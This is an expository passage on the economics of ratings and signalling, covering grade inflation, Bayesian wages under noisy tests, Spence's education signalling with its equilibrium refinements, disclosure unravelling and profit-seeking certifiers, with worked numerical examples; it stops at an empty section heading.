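# Ratings as signals of ability: when a rating scheme can fully reveal worker quality and when it cannot

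## What employers learn from a rating

In the economics of information, a rating is a public signal about someone whose worth outsiders cannot observe directly. Schools issue ratings when they grade students, professional bodies when they certify people who pass their exams, and online marketplaces when they put badges on freelancers' profiles. Employers use these ratings to judge what a worker is worth. The theory of ratings assumes that employers know the rule behind a rating and how often it goes wrong, and that they set pay with both in mind. Economists use the theory to work out how closely pay can then match each worker's true worth.

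Grades are the most familiar case. By 2025, two-thirds of the letter grades at Harvard College were straight A's, according to *A proposal for updating grading policies* (Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, 2026). Employers and admissions officers had reported that Harvard transcripts no longer gave them useful information, and they were relying instead on informal networks, which favour students with good connections. On 20 May 2026 the university announced a limit on A's (Willingham, 2026, *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown*). The faculty had voted for it by 458 to 201 (Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). From the fall of 2027, an instructor may give A's to up to 20% of a class plus four more students.

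Many qualifying exams and job-training certificates report only pass or fail, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, so an employer learns that the holder met the standard but not by how much. Employers on freelance platforms hire strangers for one-off jobs and have little to go on besides signals such as ratings and applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on one such platform, Freelancer.com, before language models made applications easy to write. How closely an application fitted the job was then a good guide to the worker's ability, with an estimated correlation of 0.55. When they simulated the same market without that signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers write their own applications, while ratings come from someone else,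 but employers lose in the same way when either signal becomes uninformative.

### The model

The worker knows his ability, a fixed number written θ (theta), but employers do not. Employers care about his quality, q, which is what he is worth to them in money. Some models take quality as given, like a talent the worker already has. In others, including Xiao's, the worker chooses his quality before the rating, and choosing q costs him c(q)/θ. The function c rises with quality at an increasing rate, and dividing by θ means that any given quality costs an abler worker less. If c(q) = q²/2, for instance, quality 1 costs 0.5 to a worker with ability 1 and 0.25 to a worker with ability 2.

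A rater publishes a rating scheme, a rule that maps each quality to a signal s or to probabilities over several signals. The rater may observe quality directly and decide how much to reveal, or may only have a test whose score depends on quality. Xiao's results are the same in both cases because employers see only s.

Employers then pay a wage equal to the quality they expect from a worker with that signal, E[q | s]. Xiao justifies this with two employers who bid simultaneously for a worker, who takes the higher offer. If one bid less than the expected quality, the other could bid slightly more and still profit. Neither wants to bid more than the expected quality, because the winner would lose money on average.

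In the model, the rater first announces the rule to workers and employers. A worker who can choose his quality does so knowing the rule. The rater then issues the signal, and employers bid. The worker's payoff is his wage minus the cost of his quality.

### A test that is right 80% of the time

Suppose there are 100 workers, of whom 50 are good (quality 1) and 50 are bad (quality 0), and none can change their quality. Employers know these proportions but cannot tell who is who. A test gives each worker a high or a low signal, and it is right 80% of the time for both kinds of worker. So 40 good workers and 10 bad workers get the high signal, and 10 good workers and 40 bad workers get the low one.

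An employer who meets a worker with a high signal needs the probability that his quality is 1. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it:

P(q = 1 | high) = P(high | q = 1) × P(q = 1) / P(high) = (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

Counting gives the same answer, since 40 of the 50 workers with a high signal are good. Their expected quality is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so employers pay them 0.8. Of the 50 workers with a low signal, 10 are good, so employers pay them 0.2.

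The good worker earns 0.8 four times in five and 0.2 one time in five, so his average wage is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The bad worker's average wage is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This average, the wage that a worker of quality q expects before the rater draws the signal, is his *interim wage*, w(q).

| | High signal | Low signal | Interim wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 workers of quality 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.68 |
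| 50 workers of quality 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Wage after the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 | |

Good workers therefore earn 0.32 less than they are worth, on average, and bad workers earn 0.32 more. Even a good worker with a high signal is underpaid, because employers know that some bad workers also have high signals. Employers break even on average, because 80% of the workers they pay 0.8 are good.

Some good workers draw the wrong signal, and those who draw the right one share it with lucky bad workers. These two losses compound. If the test is right with probability a, the gap between the interim wages of good and bad workers is (2a − 1)². The true gap in quality is 1, but the wage gap is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. At 50% accuracy the test is uninformative, and every worker expects a wage of 0.5.

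The wage after a high signal equals the accuracy of the test only because good and bad workers are evenly split. Suppose instead that only 20 workers in the hundred are good. The same test gives a high signal to 16 good workers and 16 bad ones, so the wage after a high signal is 0.5. The wage after a low signal is about 0.06, and the interim wages fall to about 0.41 for good workers and 0.15 for bad ones. A worker's pay therefore depends on the share of good workers in the group, as well as on his own quality and the quality of the test.

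In both examples, the average wage still equals the average quality, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) states the general principle that, whatever the signal, the beliefs of a person who follows Bayes' rule must average out to the belief they started with. If every possible test result would make employers more optimistic about a worker, they should have been more optimistic before the test.

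Designing the signal can sometimes benefit the designer. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of a hundred defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge, who knows all this, puts the chance of guilt for each of them at exactly one half and convicts all 60. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction at a threshold. A wage equal to expected quality has no such threshold, so as long as workers cannot change their quality, a rater can shift pay between them but cannot raise the average.

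Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, call the interim wage the interim price. They also describe it as a second-order belief, meaning what the worker believes the market will believe about him. A worker who cares only about his average pay needs to know nothing else about the rating to make his decisions. He compares w(q) − c(q)/θ across the qualities open to him. A rater can bring about only some interim wages, since a rating can only average the values of different workers.

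### Chance, coarseness and commitment

The 80% test is a *noisy* rating, because two workers of the same quality can get different signals. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) separates noise in the signal itself, such as a test score or résumé that reflects ability imperfectly, from noise in the evaluation, such as an interviewer's inattention. In an example from Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), a teacher counts attendance towards the grade. If attendance is unrelated to ability, students of equal ability can get different grades, as if by chance. Raters can also add noise on purpose. Xiao mentions an exam whose passing mark the examiner draws at random, so that students do not know it when they prepare.

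A *deterministic* rating always gives the same signal to the same quality, but it can still leave employers uncertain about quality. For example, suppose a school's students have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each either gets an A or does not. If the best two-thirds get an A, employers pay 0.67 for an A and 0.17 without one. If only the best third do, which is close to the 34% that the Harvard subcommittee expected from its cap, employers pay 0.83 for an A and 0.33 without one. A student of quality 0.7 gets an A under both rules, so the stricter one raises his wage from 0.67 to 0.83, while a student of quality 0.6 loses his A and drops from 0.67 to 0.33. The average wage is 0.5 under both rules, and quality alone determines each student's grade.

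All these calculations assume that the rater follows the published rule, a strong assumption that economists call commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow think it reasonable for a school that chooses a coarse grading policy, or for an agency that chooses how to score hospitals. In Kamenica's account, the main requirement is that the labour market knows how the school assigns grades. The school may even know each student's ability before it picks its policy, provided the student body is large enough that the overall spread of ability is predictable.

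Whether a rater is tempted to cheat depends on what he wants. Xiao observes that a rater who cares only about quality has no reason to tamper with signals afterwards, because workers have already chosen their quality. A school that cares about its graduates' salaries does have a reason, since a better grade would raise a weak student's pay if employers went on trusting the grade. Harvard had a related problem. Its handbook reserved the A for "extraordinary distinction", but instructors who graded strictly feared losing students to more generous courses, so each had reason to be lenient whatever the others did. Employers in such a case apply Bayes' rule to the grades instructors actually give, rather than rely on the handbook's standard.

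Commitment may not always be necessary. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) considers a sender who gathers evidence in private and then decides which of it to disclose. The audience can verify whatever it sees but does not know how much the sender is holding back. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as with full commitment. That result requires evidence the audience can check, however, and employers can rarely check the marking behind a transcript. Most models of ratings still assume commitment.

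### Learning quality and learning ability

So far, each worker's quality has been fixed. If workers choose their quality, the pool of workers and their wages depend on each other. With the same 80% test, each worker can now have quality 0 at no cost or quality 1 at a cost of c(1)/θ. If employers expect half the workers to choose quality 1, doing so raises a worker's interim wage by 0.36, so only workers whose cost is below 0.36 will choose it. The employers' expectation is correct only if half the workers have costs that low. If employers instead expect nobody to choose quality 1, they pay 0 after either signal, by Bayes' rule. Nobody then has a reason to choose quality 1, so this expectation is also correct.

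Both outcomes are perfect Bayesian equilibria, the concept that Xiao and most of this literature use. Each worker does what is best for him given the wages, and employers use Bayes' rule to form beliefs from what workers actually do. The rule gives no answer when employers see a result that should never occur. Suppose a test reports quality exactly and every worker chooses a quality of either 0 or 1. If a worker turned up with a score of 0.7, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, so the modeler must specify what employers believe. Xiao, for example, can let employers assume the worst about a worker who arrives with no result and pay him nothing, which gives everyone a reason to take the test. Such impossible results do not arise when noise can produce any signal from any worker, as in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*.

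When workers choose their quality, employers may learn a worker's quality without learning his ability. A rating fully reveals quality if employers can infer each worker's quality q exactly from his signal, in which case his wage equals q. It fully reveals ability if they can also infer his ability θ, which requires workers of different ability to get different signals. If quality is fixed and always higher for abler workers, employers who know one can work out the other. But when workers choose it, if a pass requires quality 1 and extra quality earns nothing, everyone who passes has quality exactly 1, so employers learn his quality from the pass but not his ability.

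With the cost c(q) = q²/2, reaching the standard costs a worker of ability 0.6 about 0.83 and a worker of ability 0.9 about 0.56. Both find this worthwhile for a wage of 1, and neither has any reason to exceed the standard. Each earns what he is worth to the employer. But if the employer later needs someone who can go well beyond the standard at a reasonable cost, he cannot tell from the certificate which of the two he has hired.

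## Ability shown by costly effort, 1973 to 1987

Employers can sometimes learn a worker's ability even when nobody rates him. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) describes a market in which workers decide how much education to get before they look for a job. Employers see each worker's education, infer his ability from it and pay him what they expect him to be worth. In Spence's main example, education does not raise ability, so it affects pay only through what employers infer. A worker of ability θ is worth θ to every employer, and an amount of education e costs him e/θ in money, time and effort.

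Employers in this market begin with a belief about what education indicates, rather than a rule announced by a rater, and offer wages to match. Workers choose their education in response. After hiring, employers find out what the workers are worth and revise the belief if they need to. Spence defined an equilibrium as a belief that the results of this process never contradict.

### Two kinds of worker

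In Spence's example, some workers have ability 1 and the rest have ability 2, and e units of education cost the first group e and the second e/2. Suppose employers believe that workers with at least e* units have ability 2 and the others have ability 1, and pay them wages of 2 and 1. Then no worker has a reason to choose any amount of education except 0 or e*.

A worker of ability 1 who meets the standard e* nets 2 − e*. He prefers not to meet it if that is less than the wage of 1 he would get otherwise, so e* must be more than 1. A worker of ability 2 who meets it nets 2 − e*/2, which is more than 1 as long as e* is less than 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms what employers believed. Raising the standard from 1.1 to 1.9 gives employers no new information and lowers the net payoff of each worker of ability 2 by 0.4.

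The version with the least effort sets e* at 1. The less able worker is then indifferent, and economists assume that he stays at 0. They call this the Riley outcome because *Informational Equilibrium* (Riley, 1979) singled it out. The able worker earns 2 and keeps 1.5 after the 0.5 cost of his effort, while the less able worker keeps 1.

The alternative is pooling, in which nobody gets any education and everyone earns a wage equal to the average ability. If a share p of workers has ability 1 and the rest have ability 2, the average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p. Less able workers always prefer this to a wage of 1. Able workers prefer it when 2 − p is greater than 1.5, which means fewer than half of all workers have low ability.

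| Share of workers with ability 1 | Everyone's wage under pooling | Able worker's net pay under separation | Less able worker's pay under separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last two columns never change, because the conditions on e* do not involve p. If only one worker in ten has low ability, separation leaves each able worker worse off by 0.4 and each less able worker worse off by 0.9. An able worker cannot avoid this loss by giving up education on his own, because employers would then take him for a worker of ability 1.

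### Single crossing

Separation works here because a worker of ability θ needs 1/θ in extra pay for each extra unit of education, so a less able worker needs more. If a worker of ability 1 is willing to choose a job that requires more education and pays more over one that requires less and pays less, a worker of ability 2 must strictly prefer to do so. This requirement is called the *single-crossing condition* because, on a graph of wages against education, the line joining the combinations a worker likes equally is flatter for an abler worker, and the lines of two workers of different ability cross only once. Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain in their survey of the field, *Signalling*, that when the condition holds, an abler worker never ends up with less education than a less able one.

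If education cost both groups e, both would face the same trade-off and make the same choice, so employers could not use education to tell them apart. Spence also pointed out that the condition can hold for some jobs and fail for others. A course may be easier for good engineers than for poor ones but no easier for good salesmen than for poor ones, in which case it is a useful signal only to employers hiring engineers.

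### Many levels of ability

Wolitzky's *Signaling Games* (2024), written for his students at MIT, shows how to separate workers of more than two levels of ability using as little education as possible. The least able worker gets no education, because employers cannot think any worse of him. Each worker above him gets just enough to deter the worker one level below from copying him. With abilities 1, 1.5 and 2, the amounts are 0, 0.5 and 1.25. Without the middle worker, the worker of ability 2 would need only 1 unit.

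Now let ability take every value from a lowest level θ₀ upwards, and write e(θ) for the education that a worker of ability θ chooses. If he chose the education of a worker of ability t instead, employers would pay him t and his net pay would be

t − e(t)/θ.

In equilibrium he must do best by choosing t = θ, so the derivative of this expression with respect to t must be zero there. That gives 1 − e′(θ)/θ = 0, or e′(θ) = θ. Since the least able worker chooses e(θ₀) = 0, integrating gives

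e(θ) = (θ² − θ₀²)/2.

No worker gains by departing from this schedule, even by a lot. With the schedule substituted in, the derivative of net pay is 1 − t/θ, which is positive when t is below θ and negative when t is above it. Net pay therefore rises until the worker reaches his own place on the schedule, t = θ, and falls after that.

Every worker has a different amount of education, so an employer who sees e can work out that the worker's ability is √(θ₀² + 2e). Each worker's wage equals their ability, and since quality equals ability here, the market fully reveals both.

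After the cost of education, the worker keeps (θ² + θ₀²)/(2θ). If abilities are spread evenly from 1 to 2, the most able worker gets 1.5 units of education at a cost of 0.75 and keeps 1.25. If nobody got any education, everyone would earn 1.5, so full revelation leaves even the most able worker worse off than pooling would.

### Beliefs about education that nobody chooses

Besides the separating standards between 1 and 2, the two-type market has equilibria in which all workers get the same education. Employers may believe that workers with at least e* are an average mix and that anyone with less has ability 1. Everyone then gets e* to avoid the low wage, provided that e* is no more than 1 − p. If half the workers have low ability (p = 1/2), every job can require half a unit of education even though employers learn nothing from it. Spence concluded that a job requirement can last forever without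 serving any purpose.

These equilibria last because employers never see evidence against their beliefs. Suppose the standard is 1.8 and an able worker considers stopping at 1.2. Employers believe that anyone below 1.8 has low ability, so they would misjudge him and pay him 1. Since nobody stops at 1.2, Bayes' rule does not determine what employers should believe about someone who does. The modeler is free to choose that belief. Kreps and Sobel describe employers in such cases as threatening workers with beliefs.

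Spence used the same freedom to show how two identical groups can fare differently. Suppose men and women have the same mix of abilities and the same costs, and employers judge each sex by its own past results. Employers may then require 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women. An able man keeps 1.45 and an able woman 1.05. The employers have no prejudice, and their hiring results confirm both standards.

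Riley narrowed the possible outcomes by looking at how employers compete. He showed that with a continuum of qualities the market has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of offers that nobody wants to change while the others keep theirs. In the two-type market, the problem arises when low-ability workers are rare. If they make up 10% of workers, an employer can break the Riley outcome by offering 1.8 to workers without education. Everyone accepts, since able workers keep only 1.5 otherwise, and the employer gains 0.1 per worker because workers are worth 1.9 on average. But a rival can then offer 1.95 to anyone with 0.2 units of education. Able workers move, because they would keep 1.85. Less able workers stay, because they would keep only 1.75, so the first employer now pays 1.8 to workers who are worth 1.

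In what Riley called a *reactive* equilibrium, an employer foresees such reactions and does not make the first offer. Riley showed that only one such equilibrium exists. Fernandez and Engers (1987), in *Market Equilibrium with Hidden Knowledge and Self-Selection*, extended the result to very general conditions and found that the reactive equilibrium is always the separating outcome that workers like best.

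The result depends on which reactions employers expect. Kreps and Sobel contrast it with a 1977 proposal by Charles Wilson, in which employers withdraw offers that have started to lose money. If the first employer withdraws his offer of 1.8, the less able workers also go to the rival, who then pays 1.95 for workers worth 1.9 on average. The rival foresees this and does not make his offer, so pooling can survive.

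### The intuitive criterion and the Stiglitz critique

Other economists kept Spence's order of events, in which workers choose first, and restricted what employers may believe about unexpected choices. The best-known restriction is the *intuitive criterion*, from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Suppose that in the market with 10% low-ability workers, nobody has any education and everyone earns 1.9, and then one worker unexpectedly gets 0.15 units of education.

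Under the criterion, employers first consider who could gain by getting 0.15 units. Employers would pay at most 2. A worker of ability 1 would then keep at most 1.85, less than the 1.9 he already has, while a worker of ability 2 could keep up to 1.925. Employers should therefore conclude that a worker who gets 0.15 units has ability 2, and pay him 2. But then every able worker wants to get 0.15 units, so the pooling equilibrium collapses.

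The same reasoning rules out wasteful separation. A worker of ability 1 would never choose more than 1 unit, whatever employers inferred from it, so employers should infer that anyone who does is able. Able workers then have no reason to choose more than 1, and the Riley outcome is the only equilibrium that remains in the two-type market.

Wolitzky explains why the criterion is weaker with three or more types. A worker in the middle who tries to stand out can count only on the wage for middling ability. To rule out the least able worker, however, the middle worker must get so much education that the least able would refuse it even for the top wage, and the middle worker may not gain from that much education either. Economists then often use a stricter test called D1. Under D1, employers rule out one type as the source of a surprising choice if some other type would gain from it at every wage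 where the first would at least break even. In Spence's model, D1 selects the Riley outcome for any number of types.

Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion "is not completely intuitive", and reported an objection by Joseph Stiglitz. If employers think that everyone with 0.15 units of education has ability 2, they must also think that everyone still without education has ability 1, and pay them 1. A less able worker would then get 0.15 units too, since he would keep 1.85 instead of 1. Employers who foresee this will pay only the average, 1.9, for 0.15 units. An able worker would then keep 1.825, less than he had to begin with, so he would not get the education. The flaw in the criterion is that it changes what employers believe about one amount of education but not what they believe about the other.

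The objection matters most when low ability is rare. Kreps and Sobel imagine a used-car market in which 99% of the cars are good. If sellers separate, the owners of good cars must all offer long warranties because of the 1% that are bad. The warranties stay just as long however rare bad cars become, but are unnecessary once there are none. Similarly, under separation in Spence's market, an able worker's net pay jumps from 1.5 to 2 when the last low-ability worker leaves. Under pooling, the wage is 2 − p, where p is the share of low-ability workers, so it rises smoothly to 2 as p falls to zero.

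Riley later worked with Cai and Ye on a test that would not select separation in such cases (*Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, 2006). Another response is to assume that employers observe education with some error, so that no observation is impossible.

### Choosing between whole equilibria

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, accepts Stiglitz's objection and compares entire equilibria instead of single deviations. When a worker arrives without education, employers infer that he has ability 1 under separation, but that he could have either ability under pooling. Zeng argues that employers should expect workers to follow the equilibrium that pays them more. With two types, this selects the Riley outcome if more than half of workers have low ability and pooling otherwise.

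However, workers may disagree about which equilibrium is better. In one example, 35% of workers have ability 1, 20% have ability 2 and 45% have ability 3. Their net pay in three of the possible equilibria is as follows.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation (Riley outcome) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Full pooling | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Top two types pool | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

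The ablest workers prefer the last equilibrium, while the middle workers would rather pool with everyone. If the ablest leave the full pool, employers will pay workers without education only 1.36, the average quality of those who remain. The middle workers then follow the ablest and keep 1.85. Zeng calls this process unraveling, and one equilibrium is more *persuasive* than another if it can attract all the workers it needs in this way.

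Zeng proves that in games like Spence's, with single crossing and a finite number of types, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the ablest worker the highest net pay, with ties broken by the net pay of the next ablest. An earlier test by George Mailath and colleagues also answers Stiglitz's objection, but it does not distinguish between the last two rows of the table in the three-type example. Zeng's test selects only the last row, where employers cannot tell ability 2 from ability 3, so on this reasoning the market does not fully reveal ability even though it could.

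The proof assumes that employers expect the outcome the ablest workers prefer. That is plausible where workers move first. Zeng notes that an earlier model of learning by trial and error, by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, points to the same outcome when there are two types of worker. Outside this class of games, the test can be circular, with each of two equilibria more persuasive than the other.

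### How much separation costs

Where workers do separate, part of what they gain goes on education. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure this waste as a share of what a worker gains when employers recognise his ability instead of taking him for the least able. They let pay rise by β% when perceived ability rises by 1%, and let the cost of any given education fall by σ% when true ability rises by 1%. If both percentages are the same at every level of ability, and the least able worker is worth nothing, the waste is

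β/(β + σ).

In Spence's continuous case, with wages equal to ability and a cost of e/θ, both numbers are 1, so workers waste exactly half of their gain from recognition if the least able worker has ability 0. The schedule derived above gives the same result, since with θ₀ = 0 a worker of ability θ earns θ and spends θ/2. Half is the minimum in this case. If the least able worker has ability 1, a worker of ability 2 gains 1 from recognition and spends 0.75 of it.

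Making education harder does not reduce the waste. If every course took twice as much effort for everyone, workers would take half as many courses and put in the same total effort. Frankel and Kartik apply this to whether college admission tests should be easier or harder, and conclude that neither change would necessarily affect the total waste. A test that gives abler students a bigger advantage would reduce the waste, because such a test raises σ. If σ were 3 and β stayed at 1, the waste would fall to a quarter.

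Competition for a fixed number of prizes increases the waste. Suppose N candidates compete for one job that goes to the most able, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ equal to 1. The waste is then (N − 1)/N, which is 50% with two candidates and 90% with ten.

Whether the information justifies the spending on education depends on how employers use it. In Spence's example they use it only to set wages, and the average wage equals the average quality whether workers separate or pool, so spending on education is a pure loss to workers as a group. Spence acknowledged that in reality the information might help put the right people in the right jobs. Frankel and Kartik model such a benefit by letting employers invest more in abler workers, which makes pay rise faster than ability. When β and σ are both 2, separation is better overall only if ability varies so much that its standard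 deviation exceeds its mean. At σ = 8, the standard deviation need only exceed half the mean. Frankel and Kartik use constant percentages as a convenient benchmark and do not claim that real labour markets have them.

### What full revelation requires

Even with single crossing, workers can fully separate only if the range of education levels is wide enough. With abilities from 1 to 2, the most able worker must be able to get 1.5 units of education. If schools offer at most 1 unit and abilities are spread evenly, workers with ability up to 1.5 still separate, but everyone above that takes the full unit and earns the group's average of 1.75. A worker of ability 1.5 is indifferent between separating and joining that group, with a net payoff of about 1.08 either way.

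Education may also fail to reveal ability if some levels of it are unavailable. If the two-type market offered only a half-unit course and a three-unit course, the less able would copy anyone who took the short one, and the long one would cost an able worker 1.5 to gain 1. Spence gave a similar example. A maximum wage can also hide differences in ability. Han, Sam and Shin (2025), in *Optimal Wage Band for Job Matching with Signaling*, find that the ablest workers then all choose the same education, because employers cannot pay more to those who get more of it.

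Separation also requires employers to be sceptical enough about workers with too little education. In the Riley outcome with two types, nobody chooses an amount between 0 and 1, so wages for those amounts depend on what employers believe. If employers paid 2 for half a unit, both groups would choose it and separation would end. To prevent this, employers must pay no more than 1 + e for any amount e below 1, or 1.5 for half a unit. Such beliefs hardly matter in the continuous case. Workers there choose every amount from 0 to the top of the schedule, so employers have evidence about each one, and nobody can earn more than the highest wage by going beyond the top.

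Finally, employers have to see the education itself. If they see only a test score that measures it with error, or a transcript from a school that chose how much to report, they cannot infer a worker's exact ability from his place on the schedule.

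## Certifiers who choose what to disclose, 1981 onwards

Employers see a transcript or certificate only if someone decides to show it to them. But in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if workers can prove their quality free of charge, even those who would rather say nothing end up revealing it. Economists call this argument *unravelling*.

Suppose quality is fixed and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each worker has a document that proves his quality. If nobody showed his document, employers would pay everyone the average, 0.5. Every worker above 0.5 would then gain by showing his. The average among those still silent would be 0.25, so workers above 0.25 would show theirs too, and the average would drop to 0.125. The process stops only at 0, where a worker has nothing to gain. In equilibrium, employers take silence to mean the lowest possible quality, and every wage equals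 the worker's quality.

The argument requires that workers know their own quality and that employers know they do. Employers must be able to check the documents and must draw the right conclusion when a worker shows none. Showing a document must also cost nothing.

Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia relaxed this last assumption in the early 1980s. Let disclosure cost k, and let t be the quality at which a worker is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. He nets t − k if he discloses and earns the average of everyone below him, t/2, if he stays silent. Setting the two equal gives t = 2k. At a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of workers stay silent and earn 0.1 each, and at a cost of 0.5 nobody discloses.

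Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also fails if some workers have no document. Suppose 10% have none, and let s be the wage of a silent worker. Workers who can prove only a quality below s will hide it, so the silent group contains them as well as the 10%, whose average quality is 0.5:

s = (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9s × s/2) / (0.1 + 0.9s).

The solution is s ≈ 0.24. Workers with ability below s withhold their documents and so look the same as workers who have none. If only 1% of workers had no document, s would still be about 0.09.

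### Lizzeri's monopoly certifier

Workers often have to pay a third party to certify their quality. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked what a profit-seeking certifier would reveal if it could observe each worker's quality exactly. The certifier announces a flat fee and a disclosure rule. Workers, who know their own quality, decide whether to pay. The certifier then publishes what the rule prescribes, and a worker cannot suppress a bad result. Employers see who has a certificate and bid for the workers.

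Suppose again that worker quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier reports quality exactly, a fee of P works like a disclosure cost, so only workers with quality above 2P pay it. Profit per worker in the market is P(1 − 2P), which is highest at P = 1/4. Half the workers then pay, and the certifier earns 1/8 per worker in the market.

Now suppose the certificate shows only that its holder paid for it. If all workers have one, employers pay each of them 0.5. If employers also believe that a worker without one has quality 0, he earns nothing, so every worker is willing to pay up to 0.5 for the certificate. The certifier charges 0.5 and everyone pays. Its profit equals the workers' total value to employers, so the workers keep nothing.

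Pass/fail certificates fall between these cases. With a pass mark of x, a worker earns (1 + x)/2 with a certificate and x/2 without one. The difference is always 0.5, so the certifier can charge 0.5 at any pass mark, and a lower pass mark brings in more customers.

| What the certificate reveals | Best fee | Workers who pay | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
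| Whether quality reaches 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Whether quality reaches 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

Exact reports earn the certifier the least because every worker pays the same fee. The best worker would pay up to 0.75 for an exact report, but the certifier has to set a fee that a worker of quality 0.5 will accept, and that worker gains only 0.25 from the report.

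Some certifiers have a reason to reveal a little. Suppose quality is spread evenly between −0.5 and 1, so that a third of workers would do an employer more harm than good. If the certifier sells to everyone, a certified worker is worth 0.25 on average and profit is 0.25. If it turns away workers below 0, a certified worker is worth 0.5 on average, two-thirds of workers pay that price, and profit rises to 0.33. Lizzeri's monopolist therefore reveals only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

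### What employers think of workers without a certificate

The certifier's profit depends on the low wage of uncertified workers. If everyone buys a certificate, employers never meet an uncertified worker, so they have no evidence about his quality. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) shows that their belief that he has quality 0 need not be arbitrary. A worker of quality exactly 0 is indifferent between paying 0.5 for a certificate that earns him a wage of 0.5 and going without one for a wage of 0. If he goes without, he is the only uncertified worker, so employers are right to believe that an uncertified worker has quality 0.

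But the same fee and empty certificate also allow an equilibrium in which nobody buys. Employers then pay uncertified workers the average, 0.5. If they would pay no more to a worker with a certificate, he loses the 0.5 fee by buying one. The certifier profits only if workers and employers both expect workers to be certified.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Suppose one certifier sells the empty certificate for 0.5 and a rival sells exact reports for 0.2. After paying the fee, a worker of quality 0.9 is left with nothing from the first certifier and 0.7 from the second. Everyone above 0.2 switches, and the first certifier's remaining customers have an average quality of 0.1, far below its fee. Once competition has driven the price of an exact report to zero, the unravelling argument applies again. No certifier can profit by pooling workers,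 because the best worker in any pool would do better with the free report.

Competition between certifiers does not always lead to full revelation. Fazeli (2019), in *Competition in Certification Markets*, models certifiers that compete on fees and strictness and finds that the leader sets a high standard and the follower a minimum one.

A monopolist may also reveal everything if it can vary its fee. In the uniform case, it could report each worker's exact quality and charge a fee equal to it. It would again earn 0.5 on average, and each wage would equal the worker's quality, but all of it would go to the certifier. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, prove that a certifier's maximum profit is the same with flat fees as with fees that depend on the result. But under flat fees, the certifier has to pool good and bad sellers so that all are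 willing to pay the same amount. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, reformers in the United States proposed that credit rating agencies charge flat fees. In this model, such a rule leaves the certifier's profit unchanged and makes the market less transparent.

### Fees as incentives for quality

Fees matter more when workers choose their quality. If employers cannot observe quality and nobody certifies it, a worker gains nothing by producing quality above 0, so employers expect 0 and pay 0. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows that a monopoly certifier raises quality, but by less than full information would.

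McClure (2015) explains the reasoning in seminar slides on that paper. The certifier would like to charge abler workers more, but it cannot see ability, and an abler worker can always produce the quality meant for a less able one and pay the fee set for that worker. To discourage this, the certifier induces less able workers to produce too little.

Suppose quality q costs a worker q²/(2θ), with ability θ ranging evenly from 1 to 2. The efficient quality is θ, where one more unit would cost exactly the 1 it is worth. If a worker of ability θ produces q, however, the certifier has to leave every abler worker an extra q²/(2θ²) for each unit of ability, and a share 2 − θ of workers are abler. Its profit from him is therefore

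q − q²/(2θ) − (2 − θ)q²/(2θ²) = q − q²/θ²,

which is highest at q = θ²/2. The least able worker produces 0.5 instead of 1, and only the ablest produces the efficient amount, 2.

The certifier can do this by reporting quality exactly and charging a fee that rises with it, from 0.375 for quality 0.5 to 0.71 for quality 2. The fee acts as a tax on quality. Employers learn each worker's quality and can infer his ability from it, because more able workers choose higher quality.

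The certifier can also charge everyone the average of those fees, 0.58, and report quality exactly only some of the time. Otherwise it issues a blank certificate, and employers pay workers with a blank certificate about 1.05. A worker of quality 0.5 gets an exact report 62% of the time and earns an average wage of 0.71, while a worker of quality 2 gets one 87% of the time and earns an average of 1.875. After the fee, they keep 0.125 and 1.29, the same as before. Workers make the same choices and the certifier earns the same profit, but employers learn less because they cannot work out the ability of anyone with a blank certificate.

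### Workers who do not yet know their quality

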